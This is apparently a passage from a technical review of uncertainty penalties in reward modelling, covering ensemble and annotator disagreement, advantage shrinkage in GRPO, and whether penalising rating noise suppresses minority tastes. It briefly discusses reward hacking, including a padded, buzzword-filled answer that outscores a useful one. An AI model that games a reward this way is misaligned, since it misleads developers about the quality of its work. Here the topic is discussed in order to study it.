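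The division penalises uncertainty only when the value is positive. With the same standard deviations, an action worth −4 points scores −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. This would be a serious problem for Bradley-Terry rewards, because adding a constant can make any of them positive or negative.

Singha tested the method on simulated robots and on small grids, where an agent should reach a goal worth 10 points but can collect 4 points by entering a trap. The ensemble's members estimate the long-term value of actions and are not reward models trained on comparisons. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting by ensemble disagreement alone reduced this to 4, by annotator disagreement alone to 9, and by both to about zero.

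The three annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one to be noisier at the traps, with a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere. Annotator disagreement therefore pointed to the traps by design. Real annotators might just as easily disagree over harmless matters of taste. In the robustness tests, UARD had almost no safety violations as noise rose to 30%, while violations by the baseline methods rose from about 6 to 23. But these tests added Gaussian noise to numerical ratings, which is very different from flipping preference labels.

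It is also unclear how well the agent did its task. Its true return on the small grid was −4.0, which is what it would get by taking all 40 allowed steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal. But its observed return was 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, although these averages differ by 13.1.

### Reducing the update

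Lowering the reward of an uncertain output trains the policy to avoid it. A gentler option is to reduce the output's influence on training. Pan and colleagues propose this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

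One bad reward can distort the advantages of the whole group. In an example from the paper, a padded answer full of buzzwords gets a reward of 20 and a useful one gets 8. The group's average is 9, so the padded answer has an advantage of 1.66 and the useful one has −0.15, which means training would discourage the useful answer.

Pan and colleagues multiply each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

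where the noise variance comes from the width of the reward model's prediction interval for that answer. The signal variance is what remains of the group's reward variance after subtracting the average noise variance. If the signal variance is 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 16 keeps 20%.

Shrinking the advantage when the interval is wide treats the predicted reward as a noisy measurement, which makes sense if a wide interval means the prediction may be wrong. But noisy ratings also widen the interval, even if the model has estimated the median rating precisely, and training would then discard good information. Shrinking the advantage also means that training discourages bad answers less when their predicted rewards are uncertain.

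Pan and colleagues used a Llama 3 reward model and datasets that include human ratings, so their tests are closer to current practice than the 2023 experiments. However, they measured only how well the intervals identified accurate predictions. Their abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. Banerjee and colleagues did train policies against an ensemble that had learned partly from human labels, but those policies were copies of GPT-2. Neither study shows whether penalising disagreement protects a large policy from noise in human labels.

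### Should developers penalise noise at all?

If developers keep collecting relevant labels, a penalty on ignorance eventually goes away, but a penalty on noise remains because more labels only make the estimate of the noise more precise. In Singha's experiments, the ensemble's disagreement tended to fall as the agent gained experience, while the annotators' disagreement at the trap stayed high, which was useful because the trap was in fact bad.

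The same penalty would do harm when readers' tastes differ. Suppose half of readers rate a poem 3 and half rate it 1, while everyone rates a duller poem 1.8. The first poem has the higher average, 2.0, but its ratings have a variance of 1. Subtracting the variance times λ = 0.5 lowers its reward to 1.5, below the duller poem's 1.8, so the policy learns to write the duller poem. More data would not correct this, because the example already assumes that the developer knows the ratings exactly.

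With preference comparisons, it isn't clear which output to penalise. Annotators may split evenly between two excellent answers, yet prefer each of them to a poor answer 95% of the time. Under the standard Bradley-Terry assumption, the noise belongs to the comparison and not to either answer. Lowering the rewards of both excellent answers because they are hard to tell apart would reduce their advantage over the poor one.

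A second experiment by Banerjee and colleagues comes close to testing a penalty on noise alone. They asked language models to imagine a diverse population and give a range of likely ratings for the aesthetic quality of a text. Training used a random rating from that range, and the true reward was the midpoint of the range, so the variance represented differences in taste. Across six combinations of policy and rating model, multiplying the KL term by this variance made results more consistent between training runs but never significantly changed the average reward. The share of runs that ended up scoring below the starting model fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in another. A stronger KL penalty could again explain the greater consistency.

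The case for caution is stronger when disagreement signals possible harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer a cautious answer in safety-critical settings but dislike it in casual conversation. A split vote can also hide a real mistake, like the wrong dose in the earlier medical example. But penalising the noise in that comparison would lower the correct answer's reward too, whereas more careful labelling would show which answer was wrong.

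Developers may also reject an answer that seriously harms a few people, even if most people like it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) asks whether a reward model should estimate average utility, the utility of a particular group or person, or a robust combination. A developer who penalises noise is choosing the robust option, intentionally or not.

Variance is a poor way to express this concern, because it treats benefits and harms to a minority alike. In the earlier example about college grants, a piece of information is worth 10 to 20% of users and −1 to everyone else. An answer worth −7.6 to 20% of users and 3.4 to everyone else has the same average value (1.2) and the same variance (19.4), so with λ = 0.1 both get a reward of −0.74.

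The full formula from Hahami and colleagues distinguishes the helpful information from the harmful answer if the developer applies it to users' values instead of ensemble members' rewards. With β = 5, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, the helpful information scores −0.02 and the harmful answer scores −1.39. This calculation requires knowing how much each answer matters to each group, which preference comparisons alone do not record.
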